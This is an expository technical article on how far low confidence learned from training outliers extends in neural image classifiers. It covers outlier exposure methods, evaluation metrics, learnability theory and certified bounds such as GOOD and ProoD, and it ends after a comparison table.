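# How far learned low confidence extends beyond the outliers used in training

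## Training a classifier to be unsure, and three meanings of "beyond the training outliers"

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort images of handwritten digits into ten numerals, or small colour photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It also gives each choice a confidence between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the probability that the choice is right. That reading can be reasonable for inputs like those in the training set, but it makes no sense for an input that belongs to none of the classes, and confidence is often high even then. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to fix this by adding training inputs from outside every class and, for those inputs, a penalty that is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. How far the resulting low confidence extends beyond the added inputs is a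 harder question, and the answer depends on what "beyond" means.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. With K classes the logits are f₁ to f_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Softmax outputs are all positive and sum to 1. Confidence is the largest of them, so with K classes it can never fall below 1/K, the value for an even split (0.1 with ten classes). Suppose a network for cats, dogs and trucks outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Multiplying them by ten widens the gaps, giving logits of 20, 10 and 0 and a confidence above 0.9999.

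Most of the networks discussed here are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds an offset, and then applies the rectified linear unit, max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer omits the rectification, and its outputs are the logits. Among inputs for which the same numbers become zero, the network only multiplies and adds. The input space therefore divides into finitely many polytopes, called linear regions, and on each one the logits are f(x) = Vx + a for a constant matrix V and vector a. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that convolutions, residual connections, and average and max pooling preserve this structure, so standard convolutional image classifiers have it too.

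Classifier training usually assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. But a deployed system can receive any input. A digit classifier's ten probabilities sum to 1 even when the input is a photograph of a shoe or television static, so the only possible warning is an even split. Hein and colleagues want an unfamiliar input to bring in redundant sensors in a car, or a human doctor to check the diagnosis in a clinic. But a safeguard that depends on low confidence won't activate if the network is 99% confident about static. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still opens with this concern, and adds financial systems to the applications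 at risk.

### The training objective

The remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

average of −log p_y(x) over training examples (x, y) + λ × average of penalty(z) over training outliers z

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class y gets a probability near 1. The second term is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K on the outlier z. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

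The penalty has two common forms. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the confidence, which ranges from −log K for an even split to 0. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, −(1/K) Σ log pₖ(z), which is also smallest at an even split but grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero.

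Researchers still start from the two-part objective in 2026, though some now doubt that uniform probabilities are the right target. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that a uniform target discards information, because a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat and the network has to unlearn that difference. They replace the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction.

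Three training methods recur in what follows, and they differ in where the outliers come from and in whether anyone searches their surroundings.

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), from Hein and colleagues, uses noise as its outliers. Half start as training images with randomly shuffled pixels, and half as uniformly random pixels. A Gaussian blur turns both into smooth blotches, and rescaling then restores the lost contrast while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, half of every training batch is noise. Using noise avoids having to guess what other kinds of images the classifier might be given. A random blotch could look like a handwritten digit, but the probability is close to zero.

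Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), from the same paper, starts with the same noise. For each noise image z, it looks for the nearby image u on which the network is most confident, and applies the penalty at u instead of z. "Nearby" means that no pixel of u differs from the same pixel of z by more than 0.3. ACET searches for this adversarial noise by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises confidence and pulls back any pixel that has left its permitted range. Hein and colleagues take 40 steps of 0.0075 during training, exactly enough to move a pixel by the full 0.3. The search is approximate, so it may miss an image in the same neighbourhood on which the network is even more confident.

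Outlier Exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues developed at the same time, takes its outliers from large collections of real data. They use web images from 80 Million Tiny Images for classifiers of 32×32-pixel images; ImageNet-22K, which has photographs in about 22,000 classes, for larger images; and sentences from Wikipedia for text. They keep these auxiliary data separate from the test outliers. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and they usually fine-tune a trained classifier instead of training a new one. The original OE applies the penalty to each auxiliary image unchanged, without searching nearby. Some later variants do search, including DivOE, which Shen and colleagues mention and which perturbs the outliers adversarially.

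CEDA and ACET differ only in the search, so comparing them isolates the search's effect. A comparison of either one with OE is harder to interpret, because the outliers, the penalty, λ and often the training schedule all differ.

### Measuring low confidence, and measuring ranking

Three metrics appear throughout this literature, and an invented example can define them. A ten-class digit classifier is tested on 20 digit images and 20 outliers. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to sixteen of the digits, 0.70 to three and 0.40 to one. It assigns 0.20 to eighteen of the outliers, 0.80 to one and 0.95 to one.

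Mean maximal confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a test set. Here it is 0.92 on the digits and 0.27 on the outliers, where the ideal is 0.10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random digit has a higher confidence than a random outlier, with a tie counting as half. The 20 digits and 20 outliers form 400 pairs. The sixteen confident digits have higher confidence than every outlier, which accounts for 320 pairs. Each of the other four digits has higher confidence than the eighteen outliers at 0.20 but lower confidence than the remaining two, which adds 72. The AUROC is therefore 392/400, or 0.98, whereas guessing would give 0.5.

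FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive, so the same classifier and images can give two different values. If the digits are positive, accepting 19 of the 20 requires a confidence threshold of 0.70. Two of the 20 outliers also pass, so FPR95 is 10%. If the outliers are positive, catching 19 of the 20 requires flagging every image with a confidence of 0.80 or less. That also flags four digits, so FPR95 is 20%.

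Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. Hein and colleagues use the opposite convention, as do Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. For both groups, FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Comparing or subtracting figures across the two conventions is a mistake. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each convention and others that mention neither. Wan and colleagues cite the OE paper for their metrics but define FPR95 the other way round. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the two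 groups and reversing the score leaves every pair in the same order.

The choice of positives also determines which data the threshold depends on. When in-distribution data (inputs from the classification task itself) are the positives, the threshold depends only on those data. Using outliers as positives makes the threshold change with each new test set of outliers, which nobody has when setting up a real system.

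AUROC and FPR95 measure ranking, so they record whether outliers get less confidence than normal inputs but not how much less. If every confidence c in the example were replaced by 0.9 + c/10, the order of the images would not change, so AUROC would stay at 0.98 and FPR95 at 10% or 20%. But the MMC on the outliers would rise to 0.93. A clinic that asks a doctor when confidence falls below 0.5 would have referred eighteen of the outliers before the change and none after it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that such metrics in general respond to the overlap between the two groups of scores but not to the distance between them.

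A network can also have low confidence without ranking well. One that outputs 0.1 for every class on every image has a perfect MMC on outliers but an AUROC of 0.5, and is useless as a classifier. So a claim that a training method "works" on a set of outliers should specify the metric. Because a network can have a good AUROC and still be severely overconfident on outliers, MMC is the direct evidence of whether low confidence extends to them, provided that confidence on the normal test set stays high.

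### Where low confidence might or might not hold

The most local question is whether a classifier stays unsure in the immediate neighbourhood of a training outlier. Suppose a digit classifier assigns equal probability to every digit on one grey blotch from the CEDA recipe, and we then change each pixel by at most 0.3, choosing the changes to raise its confidence. The altered picture is still a blotch; Hein and colleagues print several, and no digit is visible in them. But the classifier may no longer be unsure, because small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the image. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and if all of them change by 0.3, the straight-line distance from the original is 8.4. The two most distant images possible, all black and all white, are 28 apart.

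A classifier may also meet outliers from a family it wasn't trained on, where a family is a kind of outlier with a common source, such as smoothed noise or photographs of rooms. For example, a classifier for the ten animal and vehicle classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset might be trained to be unsure on smoothed noise and then shown a photograph of a house number. The photograph has edges, colours and shading, which the noise lacked, and it almost certainly lies outside every 0.3-neighbourhood of the noise used in training. Even a perfect result near the training outliers would therefore not show whether the classifier is unsure about the photograph. Success on one family also doesn't guarantee success on another. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible detector for a given kind of outlier thresholds the density of those outliers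 at x divided by the density of in-distribution data at x. Changing the family changes the numerator, which can change the best ranking. Some families are also much closer to the task than house numbers are. For example, CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks, and the related dataset CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks.

"Beyond the training outliers" can also mean far away from all valid images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Rashid and colleagues take an image of uniform noise and multiply every pixel by 10,000, so that a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 5,000. For an image the size of a digit, the result typically lies more than 160,000 units from the origin, while no two valid images are more than 28 units apart. No camera produces such an image, but milder versions can arise by accident. For example, if a program doesn't divide 8-bit pixel values by 255, every image is scaled up by that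 factor. The cleanest way to study such inputs is to move along a ray, meaning through all the positive multiples αx of one input x. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray.

The term "far-OOD" (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), used in current benchmarks, can be confusing here. When Wan and colleagues report results on far-OOD data, they mean house numbers, textures and other images whose content is remote from the training classes. These images all have pixel values in the usual range, so none of them is far away in the sense that matters for the theorem.

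## What the training loss determines and what it leaves open

Outliers affect a network only through the training loss. For OE, an explicit formula gives the output probabilities that minimize this loss. The formula is defined for every input that could appear among the training examples or outliers, and undefined for all others.

### The ideal output at a single input

Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution data at an input x, p_out(x) the density of training outliers there, and p(y|x) the true probability of class y for in-distribution data at x. Write q_y(x) for the probability that the network assigns to class y. With unlimited training data, the two averages in the OE objective become a single integral over x of

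−p_in(x) Σ p(y|x) log q_y(x) − λ p_out(x) Σ (1/K) log q_y(x)

where both sums run over the K classes. Suppose the network is flexible enough to output any probabilities at x without affecting its outputs elsewhere. Then we can minimise this expression one input at a time. Collecting terms, each −log q_y(x) has the coefficient

a_y = p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K

The probabilities must sum to 1. Under that constraint, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires a_y/q_y to be the same for every class, so the best q_y is proportional to a_y. The coefficients add up to p_in(x) + λ p_out(x), and dividing by this total gives the ideal solution:

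q_y(x) = [p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove this result and write it as a mixture. With w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)], it becomes

q_y(x) = w(x) p(y|x) + (1 − w(x))/K

The network that minimizes the training loss outputs a weighted average of the true class probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes. The weight on the true class probabilities, w(x), is the probability that x is in-distribution if outliers occur λ times as often as in-distribution inputs, so λ acts as an assumption about how common outliers are.

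Suppose there are ten classes, λ = 1, and training outliers are three times as dense as in-distribution data at a given input. Any in-distribution example at that input certainly belongs to class 1. Then w is 1/4, so class 1 gets a probability of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, and the other nine classes get 0.075 each. With OE's λ of 0.5 for images, w rises to 0.4 and the confidence to 0.46. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) point out in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that confidence in such a mixture can never exceed 1/K + w(K − 1)/K. The example reaches this limit because its label is certain.

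Confidence can also be low when w is close to 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the issuing country of a one-euro coin from a photograph. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side gets an even split across countries even though it is an ordinary input. If the training outliers are poker chips, they get an even split too, so both kinds of photograph have the same low confidence.

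The formula depends on OE's penalty. CEDA penalises the logarithm of the confidence. When the label is certain, the same calculation for CEDA gives an ideal confidence of 1 where p_in(x) exceeds λ p_out(x) and 1/K where p_in(x) is smaller, instead of a mixture of the two. In the example above, the ideal confidence would be 0.1 instead of 0.325.

Several other methods also estimate w(x) and p(y|x). One adds an extra class for outliers, whose ideal probability is 1 − w(x). Another trains a binary discriminator, a network with a single output for "in" or "out", whose ideal output is w(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues trained these methods and OE in the same way on five combinations of datasets. Each method accepted between 18% and 20% of test outliers on average, compared with 61% for ordinary classifiers. So the form of the objective seems to matter much less than whether training includes outliers.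 But the ideal solutions assume unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to them can be infinitely slow.

### Where neither density reaches

At an input where p_in and p_out are both zero, the formula reads 0/0. The argument that the loss leaves such inputs open has three premises:

1. The expected loss depends on the network's outputs only at inputs where p_in or p_out is positive.
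2. Two networks that agree at all of those inputs therefore have the same expected loss, however much they differ elsewhere.
3. For an input z where both densities are zero, some of the networks with the lowest loss split their probability evenly at z, and others put 99% on one class.

Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore doesn't determine the confidence at z, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

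Premise 3 is the most open to doubt. If z shares a linear region with training data, changing the output at z also changes it on that data. A small network might therefore be unable to vary its output at z. But in that case its architecture fixes the output there, and the conclusion still holds.

An experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows how much the architecture can matter. They trained on CIFAR-100, with OpenImages photographs as training outliers, and estimated w(x) and p(y|x) either with two separate networks or with a single network that had outputs for both tasks. The two versions have the same ideal solution because the loss terms apply to different outputs. The mixture formula converted each version's estimates into a confidence. The separate networks accepted only 0.9% of new OpenImages photographs, and the shared network 1.9%. The separate networks accepted 69% of house numbers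 and 24% of smoothed noise images, compared with 38% and 1% for the shared network. Sharing weights does not change the ideal solution, but it made a large difference on these families, which the training outliers represented poorly or not at all. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the difference on house numbers was much smaller, 13% against 9%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend drawing training outliers from a distribution with positive density on every valid image, so that no valid image is left uncovered. Uniformly random pixels have such a distribution. In the ideal solution, a network trained on them would have a confidence of 1/K on every valid image that in-distribution data never produce, including photographs of shoes and houses. Far-away inputs would remain uncovered, because no distribution over valid images gives them any density.

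### Whether smoothness fills the gaps

One objection is that trained networks generalise smoothly between data points. This is why they classify new digits correctly, so low confidence should spread from training outliers to similar inputs in the same way.

Suppose this is right, and the gap between any two logits can change by at most S per unit of straight-line distance. At a training outlier where the network gives all ten classes equal probability, all the gaps are zero. At a distance d from that outlier, no gap exceeds Sd, so the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−Sd)). This bound stays below 0.5 as long as Sd is less than log 9, or about 2.2.

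But S can't be very small, because the same network has to be confident on digits. A confidence of 0.99 requires a gap of at least 6.8 between two of the logits. If some digit lies 10 units from the outlier, S must be at least 0.68, so the guarantee extends at most 3.2 units from the outlier. ACET's neighbourhood extends 8.4 units, so even the smoothest network that is confident on digits might also be confident inside that neighbourhood.

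Smoothness also does not inherently favor low confidence. If an unfamiliar input lies nearer to the in-distribution data than to any training outlier, a smooth network may well assign it high confidence. Beyond the outermost data, the simplest continuation of an affine function is a straight line, along which the gaps between logits usually grow.

The objection is stronger if "similar" refers to the features a network learns rather than to pixel distance. A house number and a photograph of a room might both lack the features the network uses to recognise animals and vehicles. Low confidence could then carry over from one to the other, but this depends on which features the network has learned. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues report that when they used images distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier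 no better than before.

### Sparse samples inside the support

Training outliers drawn from a distribution with positive density everywhere would cover every region only if the data were unlimited. For digit-sized images with 784 independent, uniformly random pixels, the straight-line distance between two images averages 11.4 and almost always falls between 10.7 and 12.2, so a new noise image has no close neighbour in the training set. A network can still give it low confidence, because all such images share the same coarse statistics. A photograph of a shoe has different statistics, and although it lies inside the support of the noise distribution, in practice no sample will contain anything resembling it.

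Salehi and colleagues explain that ACET searches around each noise image because CEDA alone needs many samples to enforce low confidence across the whole outlier distribution. Each searched neighbourhood is still tiny compared with the space of valid images. If each pixel can move by 0.3 in either direction, the neighbourhood covers at most 0.6 of that pixel's range. For an image with 784 pixels, that is at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, of the space. Covering all valid images would therefore take nearly 10¹⁷⁴ noise images, even if the search always found the true worst case.

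The location of the training outliers therefore matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that training a classifier to separate photographs of certain classes from uniform noise can't be expected to teach it much about photographs of other classes. Real images used as training outliers are concentrated closer to the outliers a deployed classifier is likely to meet, though their distribution still doesn't match exactly.

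### The distance between training outliers and real ones

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) include this mismatch in a risk bound in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They measure it by the Wasserstein-1 distance W. Given a distance c between two inputs, W is the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move for their distribution to match that of the real outliers.

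Let R_in be a network's expected loss on in-distribution data, R_train its expected penalty on the distribution of training outliers, and R_real its expected penalty on the real outliers. For a network that minimises the OE objective on n training examples and m training outliers, the bound is

R_in + λ R_real ≤ min [R_in + λ R_train] + λLW + O(1/√n) + O(1/√m)

The minimum is over all networks of the chosen architecture, and L is the fastest rate at which the penalty can change per unit of c. The bound holds with high probability if both losses have upper limits, c is a continuous metric, L is finite, and the set of possible networks isn't too complex. Because OE's penalty is unbounded, the first condition requires bounded logits, which is reasonable for valid images and bounded weights.

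More data shrinks the last two terms but leaves λLW unchanged. The penalty rises by 3.8 when a ten-class network goes from an even split to 99% confidence in one class, with the remaining 1% spread evenly. Once LW reaches 3.8, the bound therefore allows 99% confidence on every real outlier, although the true penalty and confidence may be far lower. If c is the sum of absolute pixel differences, W is about four million for noise images scaled up by 10,000, which makes the bound practically uninformative.

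Wang and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch term with Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), which applies the penalty to the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training outliers. In the resulting bound, λL max(W − ρ, 0) replaces λLW, so the mismatch term vanishes once ρ is at least W. However, the first term becomes the smallest loss achievable against the worst distribution within ρ, and this loss cannot decrease as ρ grows. If ρ were large enough to include the in-distribution data, the penalty would push the model toward an even split on those data as well.

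Searching over all distributions is intractable, but a duality theorem turns the problem into a separate search around each training outlier x. Each search is for the input x′ that maximises the penalty at x′ minus γ times the distance c(x′, x). A larger γ keeps x′ closer to x, and DAL adjusts γ during training to keep the average distance near ρ. Because DAL limits only the average, some outliers can move far while others hardly move, whereas ACET applies the same fixed limit to every noise image.

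In practice, DAL perturbs the features in the network's last hidden layers rather than the pixels, using ten gradient steps. These features change as the network trains, so the theorem, which assumes a fixed distance between inputs, doesn't strictly cover the algorithm. DAL still outperformed OE in the 2023 experiments. Averaged over five test families, the share of outliers accepted fell from 4.7% with OE to 2.7% with DAL for CIFAR-10, and from 43.1% to 29.7% for CIFAR-100. However, training could fail when ρ and the search steps were both large.

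### When unseen outliers are learnable

The bound requires a finite W, so it gives no guarantee for arbitrary outlier distributions. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could handle arbitrary outliers after seeing only in-distribution data. They call detection learnable for a collection of pairs, each containing an in-distribution and an outlier distribution, if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error at a common rate for every pair.

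If the collection contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable, except with a trivial set of classifiers. This is because in-distribution data and outliers can overlap. Let α be the share of outliers at test time. The algorithm trains without outliers, so its classifier can't depend on α, and its expected error changes linearly with α. But the best classifier does depend on α, because it should accept inputs in the overlap when outliers are rare and reject them when outliers are common. The lowest achievable error therefore isn't linear in α, so the algorithm can't match it at every α.

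Ruling out overlap doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable either. For fully connected ReLU networks, the 2022 paper proves that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digit images with 8-bit pixels meet this condition, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. In the finite case, one rule that works is to accept exactly the images in the training set. It never accepts an outlier, but in the worst case it needs a sample comparable to the number of possible images before it reliably accepts new in-distribution data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they apply even when a detector only has to rank inputs correctly.

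In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) later found more conditions under which detection is learnable. They let the required sample size vary from one distribution to another. Even then, non-overlapping supports are not enough by themselves, which disproves a conjecture by Fang's group. But detection becomes learnable if every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from the in-distribution support. If that support also has a bounded diameter, as it must for valid images, one sample size works for all distributions. Detection can also be learnable without a minimum distance, for example when the supports don't overlap and the density of the in-distribution data can't change too abruptly.

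In the case with a minimum distance, their algorithm amounts to accepting an input if it lies within τ of some training example and rejecting everything else. Because it rejects by default, it rejects unseen families and far-away inputs without training on any outliers. The OE objective has no such default, since it contains no term for places without data. However, the rule needs enough examples to cover the in-distribution data with balls of radius τ, and that number can grow exponentially with the dimension of those data.

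## Confidence in the immediate neighbourhood of a training outlier

Regions without data begin right next to each training outlier z. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the neighbourhood of z is a small cube centred on z, cut off where pixel values would fall below 0 or exceed 1. If learned low confidence doesn't fill this cube, it hardly extends beyond the training outliers.

### Sampling noise and searching around it

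Once a network trained with CEDA assigns equal probability to every class on every noise sample, the penalty is at its minimum and no longer drives changes to the outputs nearby. ACET searches the cube around each noise sample, and its penalty stays above the minimum as long as the search can find an image that the network classifies with confidence.

The difference matters because images have so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose all ten logits are equal at a noise image z, and that near z, changing any of these numbers by one unit would change the gap between the "truck" logit and the others by 0.01, with increases raising the gap for some numbers and lowering it for others. Random changes of up to 0.3 mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by about 0.1, so the confidence stays at 0.11 or less. But if every number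 moves by 0.3 in the direction that raises the truck logit relative to the others, the gap grows to 9.2 and the confidence exceeds 0.999. A network can therefore have low confidence at z and at nearly every randomly chosen point around it, but confidence close to 1 in some corner of the cube.

Hein and colleagues tested for this by generating new noise with the training recipe and searching within ε = 0.3 of each image. The search ran for 200 steps, enough to cross the cube more than twice, compared with 40 steps in training. Each cell below gives the MMC on the new noise, then on the adversarial noise. The ideal is 0.100 for the first three tasks and 0.010 for CIFAR-100.

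| Task | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.463 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 0.102 | 0.100 / 0.162 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.720 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 0.946 | 0.100 / 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 0.985 | 0.100 / 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 / 1.000 | 0.010 / 0.985 | 0.010 / 0.013 |

On CIFAR-10, CEDA gives a perfect result on new noise, but the search finds nearby images on which its average confidence is 0.985, higher than its average of 0.946 on CIFAR-10 test photographs. CEDA's AUROC on adversarial noise is 0.032, so it is more confident on the noise than on the photograph in about 97% of pairs. ACET's AUROC is 0.999. Training with the search did not reduce accuracy here. ACET's test error was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for both CEDA and ordinary training.

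CEDA generalised in the usual sense, since the noise images in the test were new. It seems to have learned to recognise typical noise. The search finds atypical images that lie close to typical ones, and sampling during training almost never produces them. On three of the four tasks, low confidence learned from samples alone therefore extended to more samples of the same kind but not to everything immediately around them.

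MNIST is the exception, since the confidence of CEDA's digit classifier stayed at 0.102 on adversarial noise, slightly lower than the 0.162 of ACET's. Hein and colleagues note the exception but don't explain it. The result shows that sampling can be enough to keep confidence low on an easy task, or at least enough to keep this particular search from finding high confidence.

ACET also lowered confidence near real images. Hein and colleagues altered real test images to fool each classifier, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other tasks. On altered CIFAR-10 photographs, the MMC was 1.000 for CEDA and 0.633 for ACET; on altered house numbers, it was 0.995 and 0.369. ACET was trained for low confidence only on noise and its surroundings, so some of that low confidence must have carried over to the surroundings of real images.

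### Why a failed search proves nothing

A search that finds a confident image proves that one exists, so CEDA's failure on CIFAR-10 is certain. ACET's 0.112 is only a lower bound on the true worst case, because it is the highest average confidence that one search reached.

Searches for confident images around outliers are also unusually likely to get stuck. Gradient methods need a slope to follow, but if every unit in some layer has a negative input, the rectifier sets them all to zero and the network's output is locally constant. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) point out in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that a good classifier is unlikely to be completely flat around a digit but may well be flat around outliers, because training rewards an even split between the classes everywhere there. A confident image can still lie beyond the flat patch. In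 their MNIST tests, a random first move of up to 0.3 often landed the search in such a patch, where it could go no further. For some methods, they would have significantly overestimated robustness if they had not also tried the images that fooled other networks.

Meinke and colleagues later found that two published defences, including a version of ACET trained on photographs, were far less robust than their original evaluations suggested.

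### Bounding confidence without searching

A certificate is a proven upper bound on the network's confidence across the whole neighbourhood, and computing it doesn't require a search for the image with the highest confidence. The standard method is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image.

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output that estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution:

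h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

g = 0.4 − 2h

p(in|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

Let the outlier be (0.5, 0.4) and ε be 0.1.

1. The first input can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The hidden unit is largest when x₁ is at its maximum and x₂, which has a negative weight, is at its minimum. That gives 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. The opposite choice gives 0.8 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.3. Both are positive, so the rectifier changes neither, and h lies between 1.3 and 1.9.
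3. The output weight is negative, so g is largest when h is smallest, at 0.4 − 2.6 = −2.2.
4. Hence p(in|x′) is at most 1/(1 + e^2.2), or 0.10, for every x′ in the neighbourhood. At the outlier itself it is 0.06.

A larger network repeats steps 2 and 3 in each layer, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. The bound is exact in this example, but usually it isn't, because the method treats units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. If two units both copy x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this accumulate with depth, so the bounds are useful mainly for fairly shallow networks trained to keep them tight.

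GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), from Bitterwolf and colleagues, applies interval bounds to the classifier itself. It bounds the gap between every pair of logits over the neighbourhood of each training outlier and trains the network to make the largest bound small. If no gap can exceed 1, a ten-class network's confidence can't exceed about 0.23. The largest bound can start several orders of magnitude above the ordinary classification loss, so GOOD penalises roughly the logarithm of that bound and increases the neighbourhood's radius, ε, slowly during training.

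ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, leaves the classifier alone and certifies a small separate discriminator that estimates p(in|x). It combines the two networks in the mixture form that the ideal OE solution takes. Even if an attacker drives the classifier to full certainty in one class, the limit on confidence in such a mixture still applies:

confidence ≤ ((K − 1)/K) · max p(in|x′) + 1/K

where the maximum is over the neighbourhood. With ten classes and the 0.10 from the example, the limit is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.19. The discriminator has one output, so training needs one bound per outlier instead of a bound for every pair of classes, and the classifier can be as deep as its designers like. Meinke and colleagues also force the discriminator's last weights to be negative, as in the example, which matters for its behaviour far from the data.

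### Certified results on families not used in training

A certificate around a training outlier would be of little use if nothing similar held around new outliers, so both groups computed certificates for test families not used in training. They report a guaranteed AUROC, calculated using the upper bound on each outlier's confidence instead of its actual confidence. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this figure and the AUROC under an actual attack.

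Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers. Their best result was for house numbers with ε = 0.03, where the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.973 on all four test families and accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of ordinary training. The certified upper bound on confidence was also low, averaging 0.167 for CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.121 for photographs of classrooms, while the classifier's confidence averaged 0.915 on house numbers. However, the CIFAR photographs originally came from the Tiny Images collection, and although the researchers removed them before training, they are still the same sort of picture as the training outliers. The guaranteed AUROCs of 0.989 on classrooms and 0.998 on uniform noise are better evidence about unfamiliar families.

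A digit classifier trained with GOOD, without any letters, had an MMC of 0.271 on letters, compared with 0.750 for ACET and 0.879 for OE. Its clean AUROC, measured on unaltered letters, was 0.990, but its guaranteed AUROC at ε = 0.3 was 0.033, so there was almost no guarantee for the letters' surroundings. Low confidence on a new family of inputs therefore doesn't imply a guarantee around its members. Accuracy on digits fell from 99.4% to 98.7%.

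CIFAR-10 was much harder, even with ε reduced to 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The training outliers came from Tiny Images, which contains other pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a network can't have provably low confidence around a photograph of a truck while keeping high confidence on trucks. Penalising the bound on every training outlier lowered the clean AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 0.843 with ordinary training to 0.700. GOOD₈₀ penalises the bound only on the 80% of outliers in each batch where it is lowest, and penalises the ordinary confidence on the rest. This raised the clean AUROC to 0.856, with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.423.

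GOOD₈₀'s proven minimum is below 0.5, the level of guessing, but well above the 0.110 to which an attack of the same size reduced OE, from 0.924. The guarantee is still weak in absolute terms. The average upper bound on confidence for CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.64, as high as GOOD₈₀'s average confidence on CIFAR-10 itself.

Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD₈₀ and compared it with ProoD and OE on CIFAR-10. All three methods used OpenImages photographs as training outliers, and ε stayed at 0.01. Each cell gives the clean AUROC followed by the guaranteed AUROC.

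| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Classrooms | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 94.9% | 0.911 / 0 | 0.973 / 0 | 1.000 / 0 | 0.999 / 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.4% | 0.767 / 0.471 | 0.908 / 0.434 | 0.974 / 0.706 | 0.962 / 0.729 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 / 0.461 | 0.983 / 0.533 | 1.000 / 0.583 | 0.999 / 0.382 |

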